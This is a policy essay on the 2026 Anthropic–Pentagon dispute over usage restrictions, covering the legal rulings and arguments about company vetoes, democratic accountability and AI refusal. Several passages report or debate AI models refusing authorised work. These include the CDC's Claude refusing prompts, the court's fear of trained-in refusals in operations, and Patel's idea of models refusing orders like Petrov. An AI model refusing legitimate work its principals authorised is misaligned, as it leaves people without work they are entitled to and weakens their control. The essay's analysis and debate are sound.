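# Who should control how AI is used: companies, governments and the power to refuse

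## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and what a veto over AI means

Governments buy much of their artificial intelligence from private companies. Only a few firms make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and some of those firms sell them on terms that allow most uses but prohibit others. When the customer is a state, and especially when it is an army, these terms raise the question of whether the company that built the system should have a say in what the government does with it, or whether the government should decide alone, within the law.

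In 2026 the question reached the American courts. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a security risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

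### The powers behind the word "veto"

Hegseth's word, "veto", covers several powers that work in different ways. A company can restrict use by contract, through a usage policy that lists what the customer agrees not to do with the model. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was only a promise of this kind by the customer. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the two lawsuits, recorded that Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

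A company can also train the model to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Training may not have been the whole cause, because the commercial version also has safeguards that can intervene during use. Where the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can take the blunter step of closing the customer's account, which ends the use at once. Another option is to decline to sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to this when he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

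Governments have powers of their own, and the mildest is to buy from another company. Hours after the break with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced a deal to put ChatGPT into classified military systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A government can also exclude a supplier, as Hegseth did with a supply-chain risk designation, which keeps a company's products out of certain federal systems and contracts on security grounds. It can compel a company to supply it, which Hegseth also threatened to do under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. It can block a release, for instance by requiring developers to obtain a licence before they sell a new model and then refusing to grant one. Finally, it can take ownership,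 either by nationalising the company or by holding a golden share, which gives the holder a veto over specified company decisions.

A company can veto a use of its model through a contract term, a trained refusal or a closed account. One customer then can't do some or all of what it wanted, but the model stays on the market. A licence requirement lets the state veto a model's release, in which case nobody gets the model for any purpose. The state can also use compulsion or ownership to overrule a company that has refused, though neither blocks anything by itself.

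Much of the 2026 dispute was about what kind of veto Anthropic wanted. The company said it wanted limits on its own product, while Hegseth said the company wanted control over what the military does. The two are equivalent only if the military has no other way to do what the company forbids.

### From the first contract to "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic to support classified work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier company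 to put its models on the government's classified networks. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that the military accessed the models there through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir, a software contractor.

Anthropic's usage policy applied throughout this time, though it was looser for the Pentagon than for commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had therefore accepted both restrictions for some time before it objected to them. Judge Lin found that it had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

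The Pentagon objected in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause that would let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a clause (the Pentagon also words it "any lawful use"), an officer who wants to try something new has to check only whether the law permits it, not whether the supplier does. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this general policy with a memorandum instructing the department to put the clause in any contract through which it buys AI services.

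The Pentagon was also pressing OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept the same standard, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. A senior administration official claimed that one of the three had agreed and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. The same official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

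Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. Its objection to surveillance was mainly that the law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would still allow a good deal of surveillance. The company also said that dropping the limits would betray its founders' purpose in setting it up, a claim of conscience that does not depend on how well the model performs.

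The Pentagon's case was partly practical. The official who spoke to Axios said both categories had a large grey area around them, and that the military could not work if it had to negotiate individual cases or if Claude might unexpectedly block an application. Another official told Albergotti that the dispute had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon issued only lawful orders. By that account, Anthropic was refusing things nobody had asked for, which leaves open why the Pentagon needed the two restrictions removed. The official's answer was that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

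Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, and they exchanged draft contract language. Judge Lin described the private talks as respectful throughout, but the public exchanges were less so. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, newspapers published unnamed insiders' accounts of the talks, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

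### Two disputed conversations

Two episodes from that winter did a lot of damage, and the parties give different accounts of both.

The first took place in early December, when Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would get in the way if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, and that the answer outraged Michael. An Anthropic spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said that every draft contract the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence. In a later sworn account to the court, apparently of the same exchange, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time for permission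 to make an exception to one of their red lines.

Michael was describing what someone said in a meeting, while the spokesman was also describing what the company put in writing. If the drafts did exempt missile defence, the Pentagon would not have needed to call anyone, whatever Amodei said in December. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

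The second episode followed the American raid in January 2026 that captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela. The military used Claude in the operation through Palantir. The official who spoke to Axios said that an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had played a part, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Albergotti reported that the Palantir executive also took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied this and said it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

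Someone at Anthropic may have asked a question that the company regarded as technical and Palantir heard as a moral objection. The court papers do not settle the matter. Michael told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, very probably this one, but he named no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. The Pentagon's file did not show whether the concern was about the model's competence, the law or morality. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the government acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

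### The ultimatum and the break

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February for Anthropic to accept all lawful uses.

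He threatened that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the DPA, declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, as Judge Lin later pointed out, because the first would treat the company as a danger to national security and the second as indispensable to it.

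Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Amodei said in a statement that the company could not "in good conscience accede" to unrestricted use. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that some uses could undermine democratic values or went beyond what the technology could safely do. O'Brien (2026) reported that Anthropic was not withdrawing from the talks.

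President Donald Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) also records Hegseth's statement that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. Read literally, that ban reached well past the Pentagon's own purchases and would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

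The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its shared platform, and the Treasury removed them within a week. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with doubts about staying.

### The designations and the removal of Claude

The formal paperwork came after the announcements. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum giving the Pentagon's reasons. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms narrower than the law, claimed an approval role in operations, used the negotiations for publicity, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He thus used both of the disputed conversations as grounds for calling the company a risk. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael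 emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon made its decision public on 5 March and said it took effect immediately, as Fortune (2026) reported.

There were two designations, each under a different statute. One used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law that lets the secretary keep a supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems. The other used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain security act. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that these are separate legal authorities. On 9 March, it challenged the first designation and the two announcements of 27 February in the federal district court in San Francisco, and the second designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

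Removing Claude took months. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and extended the ban to defence contractors. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products then used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

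The early court rulings did not halt the process. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the § 3252 designation and the February orders, but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers lawfully. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket summary for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

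By autumn, a spokesperson had told the trade publication MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Michael made a narrower claim on CNBC on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he was asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all and said that it was not doing so for "war activities" or for the things that Anthropic refuses to do. His answer leaves room for other uses. The rest of the government did not break with the company completely either. In April, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills.

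On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the § 3252 designation and the February orders were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work but does not bar it from the rest of the government, as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* explains. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

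## The case that elected governments should decide how AI is used

The courts are still deciding whether the Pentagon had the legal power to exclude Anthropic, but the Pentagon's supporters also appeal to an older principle, that elected civilians should decide when and how a country uses force. They say a company breaks this principle if it restricts lawful military use of its product. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, bases his argument on power instead. He predicts that states won't tolerate such a company, whether or not they should.

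### The argument from democratic accountability

In February 2026, while the talks were still going on, Emil Michael told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the Pentagon complies. He said a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy "above and beyond what Congress has passed", which he called undemocratic (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Hegseth wrote more angrily in his announcement of 27 February, reproduced by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces.

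The argument is that decisions about force and public security need authority from voters, which a company's executives don't have, so a company should not restrict what the government may lawfully do with its product. This follows only if such a restriction is a decision about force, and most of the disagreement is over that. Anthropic doesn't dispute the rest. Amodei accepted in February that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and in November he wrote that AI must be governed by "legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026) quotes that remark in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* and replies that nobody voted for the AI companies' project.

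The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, likewise objects that Anthropic marketed itself as indispensable to the country's future and then claimed a right to decide when the country could use its technology.

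Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, gave a reason why even modest terms might transfer authority. In a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he asked what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive, and whether it is defensive to park a carrier group off the coast of a country that considers the United States the aggressor. Anyone who can enforce a restriction gets some say in what its words mean. Wiblin (2026), who defends Anthropic, accepts that the problem is real, because even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to judge who is a civilian.

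Some people who want tighter limits on the government also make the accountability argument. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) calls company terms "undemocratic in origin, brittle in practice". But Gantt proposes legislation, rather than letting the Pentagon use AI however it chooses.

### Whether refusing is a form of control

Fortune (2026) reported Michael's allegation on X that Amodei wanted "to personally control the US Military". But Anthropic's terms only stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to build autonomous weapons or conduct surveillance, not from doing so by other means. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, described the quarrel as an ordinary procurement disagreement, in which companies decide what to sell and on what conditions, and a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere. The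 Pentagon did so within hours. *Selective Virtue* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by the retired army officer Scott Rutter that is otherwise harsh on Anthropic, likewise observes that when one supplier declines, the government's requirements "migrate" to another.

AFPI's answer depends on the word "embedded". A company can do real harm if it sells to the army and then holds to its restrictions after planners have built their work around the product, whereas a company that never sold leaves the army as it was. But the Pentagon, not the company, asked to change the terms. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Biden officials who signed the first deals had been "asleep at the wheel". He said he found 25 pages of prohibitions, including one on planning strikes with missiles or bombs. A new administration can reasonably want better terms than its predecessor accepted. However, Hegseth's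 own department had signed with both restrictions in force, so it is hard to argue that the company surprised the military with them. The strength of AFPI's argument depends on how hard Claude was to replace.

Wiblin answers the democratic charge by arguing that undemocratic states are the ones that make people work on projects they oppose or face crushing retaliation. That is a good objection to compulsion, but the accountability argument doesn't need compulsion. A government could agree with everything Hegseth said about authority and conclude only that it should never sign a contract with such restrictions. Wiblin concedes that the practical worry might justify ending the contract. The accountability argument therefore seems strong to both sides when applied to how governments should buy. It makes a much weaker case for requiring companies to sell, and it gives no obvious support to Hegseth's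 order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

### Who "the government" is

The demand for "any lawful use" came from a Hegseth memorandum that Congress never voted on, though Michael spoke as if Congress, the president and the agencies had settled the matter together. He did cite existing law, calling the country's surveillance statutes "robust" and saying the Pentagon had long had its own regulations on autonomy. But a practice can be lawful simply because legislators never thought about it. Amodei's example was that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

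Ben Thompson thinks Anthropic is wrong about who should decide, but he shares this worry. He told TBPN, a technology talk show, that many of society's protections depended on friction, which computers have reduced and AI will reduce much faster. He wants Congress to pass a new law. If he is right about the friction, Congress hasn't made a decision about bulk surveillance, so a company that refuses to help with it isn't overriding one.

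Thompson replies that somebody has to decide in the meantime. If legality isn't the standard, he said, a private executive is choosing, and voters can remove a president but not Amodei. This seems right as a comparison between two people who might direct the armed forces. It is less convincing about domestic surveillance, where legal limits exist partly to restrain whoever won the last election. Talking Points Memo's *Anthropic's Fight With the Pentagon* similarly argues that a company is responsible to the whole constitutional order and not primarily to an administration.

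Public opinion doesn't clearly favour Hegseth either. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use as said the military should use the tools however it wants. That weakens Hegseth's claim to be speaking for "the American people", but it gives Amodei no authority. Voters who want the restrictions could elect a Congress that writes them into law.

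### Boeing's planes and Anthropic's model

Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting in February that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses the planes it buys, and that the same should be true of Claude, according to CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*. The Washington Times (2026) gave the example of Ford, which built thousands of B-24 bombers during the Second World War without asking to review target lists or reserving a right to object to missions.

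The comparison with Boeing is a good argument against letting a supplier choose which missions to support. No air force could plan if Boeing could ground a plane because it disliked the target. But Anthropic's policy ruled out kinds of use in advance, which is closer to selling transport planes on condition that the buyer doesn't turn them into bombers.

Ford also knew what a bomber was for, and agreed to that use by building one. AI is different because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed, its possible uses on the battlefield keep changing. A company that licenses a model to analyse foreign intelligence has not agreed to let it analyse data about people in the company's own country, though the same software can do both. A defender of the analogy can answer that armies also buy trucks and computers, which have many uses, and that the makers don't usually ask for a say in how they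 are used. But practice varies. Despite criticism of Anthropic's terms, Gantt says that restrictions on use are generally legal and commonplace, and Castro mentions a group of companies that pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots.

Aircraft makers do set some limits, by telling buyers what speeds and loads a plane can bear. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is largely similar, because it concerns reliability. Reliability mostly doesn't explain its objection to surveillance, since Claude might be very good at that. Hegseth's analogy is therefore a stronger argument against the surveillance restriction than against the one on weapons.

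Michael himself later gave a reason to doubt that a model is just another piece of equipment. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that he complained on CNBC about a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model", which is not a complaint people make about a Boeing aircraft. If he is right, the Pentagon has more reason to be careful about which model it buys, but less reason to expect the rules for aircraft to apply to models.

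### A supplier that might object in mid-operation

The Pentagon's operational argument is that a commander needs to know that a tool will work. It doesn't depend on democracy, and a dictator's generals could make it too. Michael gave Pirate Wires the example of hundreds of drones attacking a sleeping base at night. People couldn't fight off that many, but an AI-guided laser could shoot them down. Anthropic agreed to an exception for that. He raised a similar scenario with his question about hypersonic missiles. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he recalled telling the company. He wanted a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle" (quoted from a podcast in Gairola, 2026).

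The government claimed in court that Anthropic might shut Claude down at any time because of the company's "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But Anthropic showed Judge Lin, without rebuttal, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. The model does not change by itself either. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

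A refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model is harder to dismiss, because it could occur during an operation without anyone at the company acting. The D.C. Circuit's majority took this risk seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Testing reduces the danger, but testers can't foresee every situation, just as Michael couldn't list every exception.

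This reasoning applies to many other suppliers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that an ordinary software company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and that under the ruling the government could treat this as a supply-chain risk too. The Pentagon's best reply is probably that a commander can plan for a cutoff over an unpaid bill but not for one over a supplier's moral objections. But Wiblin says that Anthropic's contract did not let it cut the military off suddenly, and that the government accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI. If the government could accept those conditions from OpenAI, its worry must be about Anthropic's judgement in particular, or about what Anthropic might train into its next model.

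### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson's essay from early March begins by arguing that international law binds states only as far as someone can enforce it. Nuclear weapons therefore matter because they limit what the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. If AI is that powerful, he argues, a company that makes it is building a power base that could rival the US military. He thinks no state would tolerate this, so Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson concedes that current models are nowhere near this powerful and says he is describing where Amodei thinks they are going. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, forecasts more bluntly, in remarks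 quoted by Asia Times, that the state will nationalise Silicon Valley's technology if the industry takes people's office jobs and also lets down the military.

Thompson told TBPN that the essay was "not a normative article" and that by "intolerable" he meant intolerable to those with power. The essay is less neutral than he claimed, since he writes in it that he does not want a San Francisco executive making these decisions. Wiblin complains that Thompson shifts from predicting what powerful actors will do to telling everyone else to accept it.

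But if Thompson's account is only a description, it gives Anthropic a reason to be careful, just as a shopkeeper has a reason to pay a gang that burns down the shops of people who don't. The power to ruin Anthropic would not give the government a better claim to the company's obedience, any more than burning down shops gives the gang a better claim to the money. Anyone who accepts Thompson's description can still think the government is wrong, and might well conclude that courts and legislatures should make it harder for a state to behave like this.

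The prediction has been partly right so far. The government did try to hurt Anthropic, but by late November the company had not given in or collapsed, and Amodei was still running it. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's value had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Thompson can fairly say that the real test will come when AI is much stronger. Wiblin also doubts that fear of a rival power explains what the government did. In March he argued that a government with that fear would have worried about the whole industry, tried to stop designs leaking to China and asked Congress for new powers. It had instead punished one company over its contract terms.

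### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The venture capital firm a16z offers a thought experiment in which a private company invents the atom bomb. The company sells the government bombs with a switch that disarms them over cities, but keeps its own arsenal, where it can turn that switch off. The second arsenal is the unsettling part, and AI companies have something similar, because they keep the weights of their models and can train versions without the limits they impose on customers.

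Thompson himself pointed out two differences on TBPN. Software is much harder for a state to track and intercept than fissile material. The American government also ran the bomb programme itself, whereas AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars that they can recover only by selling to everybody. He recalled that Robert Noyce of Intel chose to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it, because the orders were too small. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was similarly small.

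A representative of Anthropic told the journalist Derek Thompson that only governments should have nuclear weapons, and that AI companies should work with government to remove abilities related to such weapons from a product that has many other uses. The state would then have a claim over the dangerous capability, while civilian customers could use the rest of the model.

This does not refute Ben Thompson's argument. Civilian sales might even strengthen it, because a company that lives on them can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. But a company that can walk away from a customer can't necessarily dictate to it. Michael counted at least four American "national champions" in AI, and a bomb maker could not dictate much to a government that had three others to buy from. That would change if one company pulled well ahead. In May, Axios reported, the administration was trying to find a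 way to use Anthropic's Mythos against cyber threats even as it defended the company's designation in court. This suggests that the administration did not think the alternatives were good enough for some purposes.

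## The case that a company may refuse some uses

Someone can agree with Hegseth that soldiers shouldn't take orders from a software company and still think Anthropic was free to refuse. Its defenders give several reasons, which don't all justify the same thing. They argue that a business may choose its customers, that a manufacturer knows where its product fails, that people shouldn't have to work on things they think are wrong, and that private refusals may help stop governments from abusing their power.

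### Choosing customers and terms

The most modest defence is that refusing some uses is ordinary commerce. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argues that companies in a system of private property may decide whom they deal with and on what terms. He also thinks the military must control its own tools, and makes the same point about Lockheed Martin's F-35s that Hegseth made about Boeing's planes. He finds these principles fairly easy to reconcile, since "neither side gets to conscript the other" and Anthropic can keep its limits and lose the contract.

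Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI action plan, expressed a similar view in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026). He said the government's message was to do business on its terms or be destroyed, and he called that a usurpation of private property. Procurement experts had told him that "all lawful use" was an abnormal term, and he pointed out that a contract for a missile doesn't contain it. He also worried about trade. When he was in government, he used to tell foreign officials who distrusted Washington that they would really be dealing with Microsoft. That reassurance is less convincing if American companies have to serve the state on demand.

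This freedom lets a company decline a sale or insist on terms that the buyer then agrees to. It gives the company no further control over a tool it has already delivered. A supplier that disabled a delivered model because it disliked a mission would be breaking its agreement. The buyer is equally free to leave, as Amodei accepted. In his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends Anthropic but says that as defence secretary he would probably have turned the deal down himself.

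AI suppliers, though, often keep working after the sale. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Under the July 2025 deals, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Refusing to build the next prototype is closer to declining new work than to interfering with a finished product.

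### What the maker knows about the model

Amodei's case against autonomous weapons rested largely on reliability. In his February statement, he said that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable but the Pentagon had not accepted. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, explained why a maker might be nervous. He compared training a model to growing something rather than building it, and warned that testing may miss a fault because models behave differently in different circumstances.

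Some of Google's researchers share this concern. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, said current models were "not robust enough" for military and classified work, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. An anonymous colleague told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google was supplying general-purpose models it had not specifically trained or evaluated for such work. The same researcher thought today's language models were too slow and too large to run on a drone, and worried more about the precedent for later systems.

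This is a good reason for a customer to listen. It carries more weight because the company gives up revenue by speaking, as one critic of the Pentagon's tactics told reporters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But it doesn't entitle the company to make the final decision. The Pentagon knows more about weapons and enemies, and can run its own tests. Kirsch also complained that Google could barely track how the military used its models after delivery, so the company's knowledge may be out of date or too general. A company that thinks a use is unsafe can publish its test results and refuse to do the engineering. This reason for refusing no longer applies if the model becomes reliable enough.

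### Conscience, and Google's change of policy

Amodei also refused on grounds of conscience, and told CBS News that crossing Anthropic's two lines would be "contrary to American values". Owners can reasonably decline to profit from something they believe is wrong. But a company's employees may disagree with its owners, as happened at Google.

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April and dozens resigned in May. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google then published principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that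 violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Letting the contract expire was well within a company's freedom to choose its customers.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Fortune, 2025). Google's *Responsible AI* explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition over it. The new principles no longer list forbidden applications. Google now considers whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Earlier that day, more than 600 employees had asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, because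 Google would have no way of knowing what the military did with its models. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that staff had less influence this time because layoffs had weakened them and Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists where they used to organise. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, says he fought the deal from inside by proposing a set of red lines, which Google never evaluated. He resigned in June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, followed in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she left because of existing military contracts, not fear of an AI apocalypse.

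Conscience gives each of these people a strong claim to stop doing work they think is wrong, even if they are mistaken. They have a much weaker claim to have the whole company stop, since some of their colleagues may be proud to do the work. No one's conscience, including an owner's, gives them a right to prevent the government from buying the same thing elsewhere.

### Refusal as a check on the state

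Amodei's January essay makes the more political argument that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. A government that used AI instead would not face those limits. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democracies, because tools that need so few operators might let a government get around the safeguards against turning its army on its own people. He concludes that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

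Patel expects AI systems to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers and police. In 1989 East German border guards refused to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at a missile-warning station, judged a report of five incoming American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. Patel argues that if machines do these jobs and always obey, nobody in the chain of command will be able to refuse.

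Patel also estimates the cost of watching everybody. He assumes that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that a model looks at a frame from each one every ten seconds. If a frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units of data a model processes) and a million tokens cost ten cents, the bill is about $30 billion a year. He expects the price to fall tenfold annually. Until now there have been too few people to look at all the footage, which is part of the friction that Thompson fears AI will remove.

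Before the dispute, legal scholars were already arguing about whether companies can act as a check on government. In an earlier article, *Surveillance Intermediaries*, Rozenshtein argued that companies can constrain government surveillance because it relies on their cooperation. He pointed to Apple, which in 2016 fought a court order to help the FBI unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Avidan Cover, whose work Fang cites in the Virginia Law Review, had argued that service providers can't constrain surveillance because they have a vested interest in cooperating. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 supports Rozenshtein's view, while Google's supports Cover's.

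Preventing abuse is a good reason to refuse uses that would let a few people dominate everyone else, but it has little bearing on logistics or missile defence. Refusal is also a fragile protection, because it depends on many companies refusing together. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google warned in an open letter that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Both companies later signed with the Pentagon. Patel doesn't think companies' courage will be enough, since other suppliers will soon have models as good as today's best. He values Anthropic's refusal mainly because it helps establish a norm that governments shouldn't do this, and he wants laws to back the norm up.

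He is also drawn to giving models a robust moral sense, so that they could refuse as Petrov did. But he admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", and that somebody has to write the model's values. He would let companies write different values and let customers choose among them. A refusal trained into a model stays there after delivery, so a company that relies on one needs to tell the buyer beforehand.

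### Wiblin's answers to three charges

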